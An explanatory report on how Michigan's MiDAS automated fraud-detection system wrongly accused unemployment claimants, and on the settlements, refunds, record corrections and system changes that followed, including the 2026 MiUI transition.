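Michigan agreed in a legal settlement to suspend collection under its automated system and review the system's findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the agency would keep delaying collection while a person's appeal was pending. People who haven't appealed need the same protection once the agency knows their cases may contain the fault.

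### Telling people, refunding them and repairing records

When the agency writes to explain the error and the payment, it should ask for a reply only if it needs information it doesn't have. MiDAS sent people two different notices with the same title and form number, which made the agency's decisions harder to understand.

A notice also has to reach the person. In October 2016 the agency posted one woman a notice that it had reconsidered her case, but the notice came back as undeliverable, as several earlier letters had. The agency has since committed to sending fraud decisions by post as well as email. When it sends a correction, it should also try phone numbers and recent addresses from other government records, where the law allows, and keep a list of people it hasn't reached.

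Sending a notice may satisfy the law even if the person never reads it. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the lawsuit. The four remaining claimants had been sent notices and offered appeals before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The court didn't decide whether the notices were adequate. An agency that wants to correct its errors should also check whether people have received the money they are owed.

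A refund should include any penalties, interest and fees as well as the original debt, and the agency should pay it without waiting for an application. Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after its reviews. But among the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017, only 13% of reversals led to a refund being owed, because in many cases the state hadn't collected anything. In the other reversals, correction meant cancelling the debt and clearing the person's record.

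Some harm remains after a full refund. Carr reports that people lost homes, went bankrupt and continued to fail credit checks. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Two dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy, and the third would have kept an existing legal test, under which she found that damages weren't available in this case. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $6,700 each before legal costs.

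Repairing the record means correcting it outside the agency's own database too, because a fraud finding may have reached a credit agency, a court, the tax authorities or another benefits office. The accountable owner should list everyone who received the wrong information, send them a correction and check that they have acted on it. The agency should also send the wrongly accused person a letter clearing her, which she can show to a landlord or lender. If the finding led to criminal charges, the agency should tell the prosecutor immediately rather than wait for the review to finish.

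### Changing the system

Refunds don't stop the fault from recurring. From August 2015 Michigan required trained staff to decide all potential fraud cases, and it later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency also promised to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks. This last change was essential because staff with only quarterly totals could have kept making the same mistake.

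After a repair, the agency should add the cases that went wrong to its test set and rerun the tests. It should then audit more cases than usual for a while. If the first 300 affected claims after the repair contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%.

Replacing a system can cause new problems. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) announced a successor to MiDAS, and the new system, MiUI, fully launched on 9 November 2026. Unemployed workers must regularly certify that they are still eligible, and the changeover may cause some to receive notices that they certified late, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The causes include the old system's downtime and a switch from fortnightly to weekly certification.

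The agency has asked workers to respond promptly to any questionnaire and says it will review each situation individually. It expects to find that in most cases the worker wasn't late or had a good reason. But the agency knows when its own system was down, so it could use those dates to withdraw many notices without asking workers to explain. This would also protect workers who never see the questionnaire, the group that MiDAS treated as guilty of fraud.
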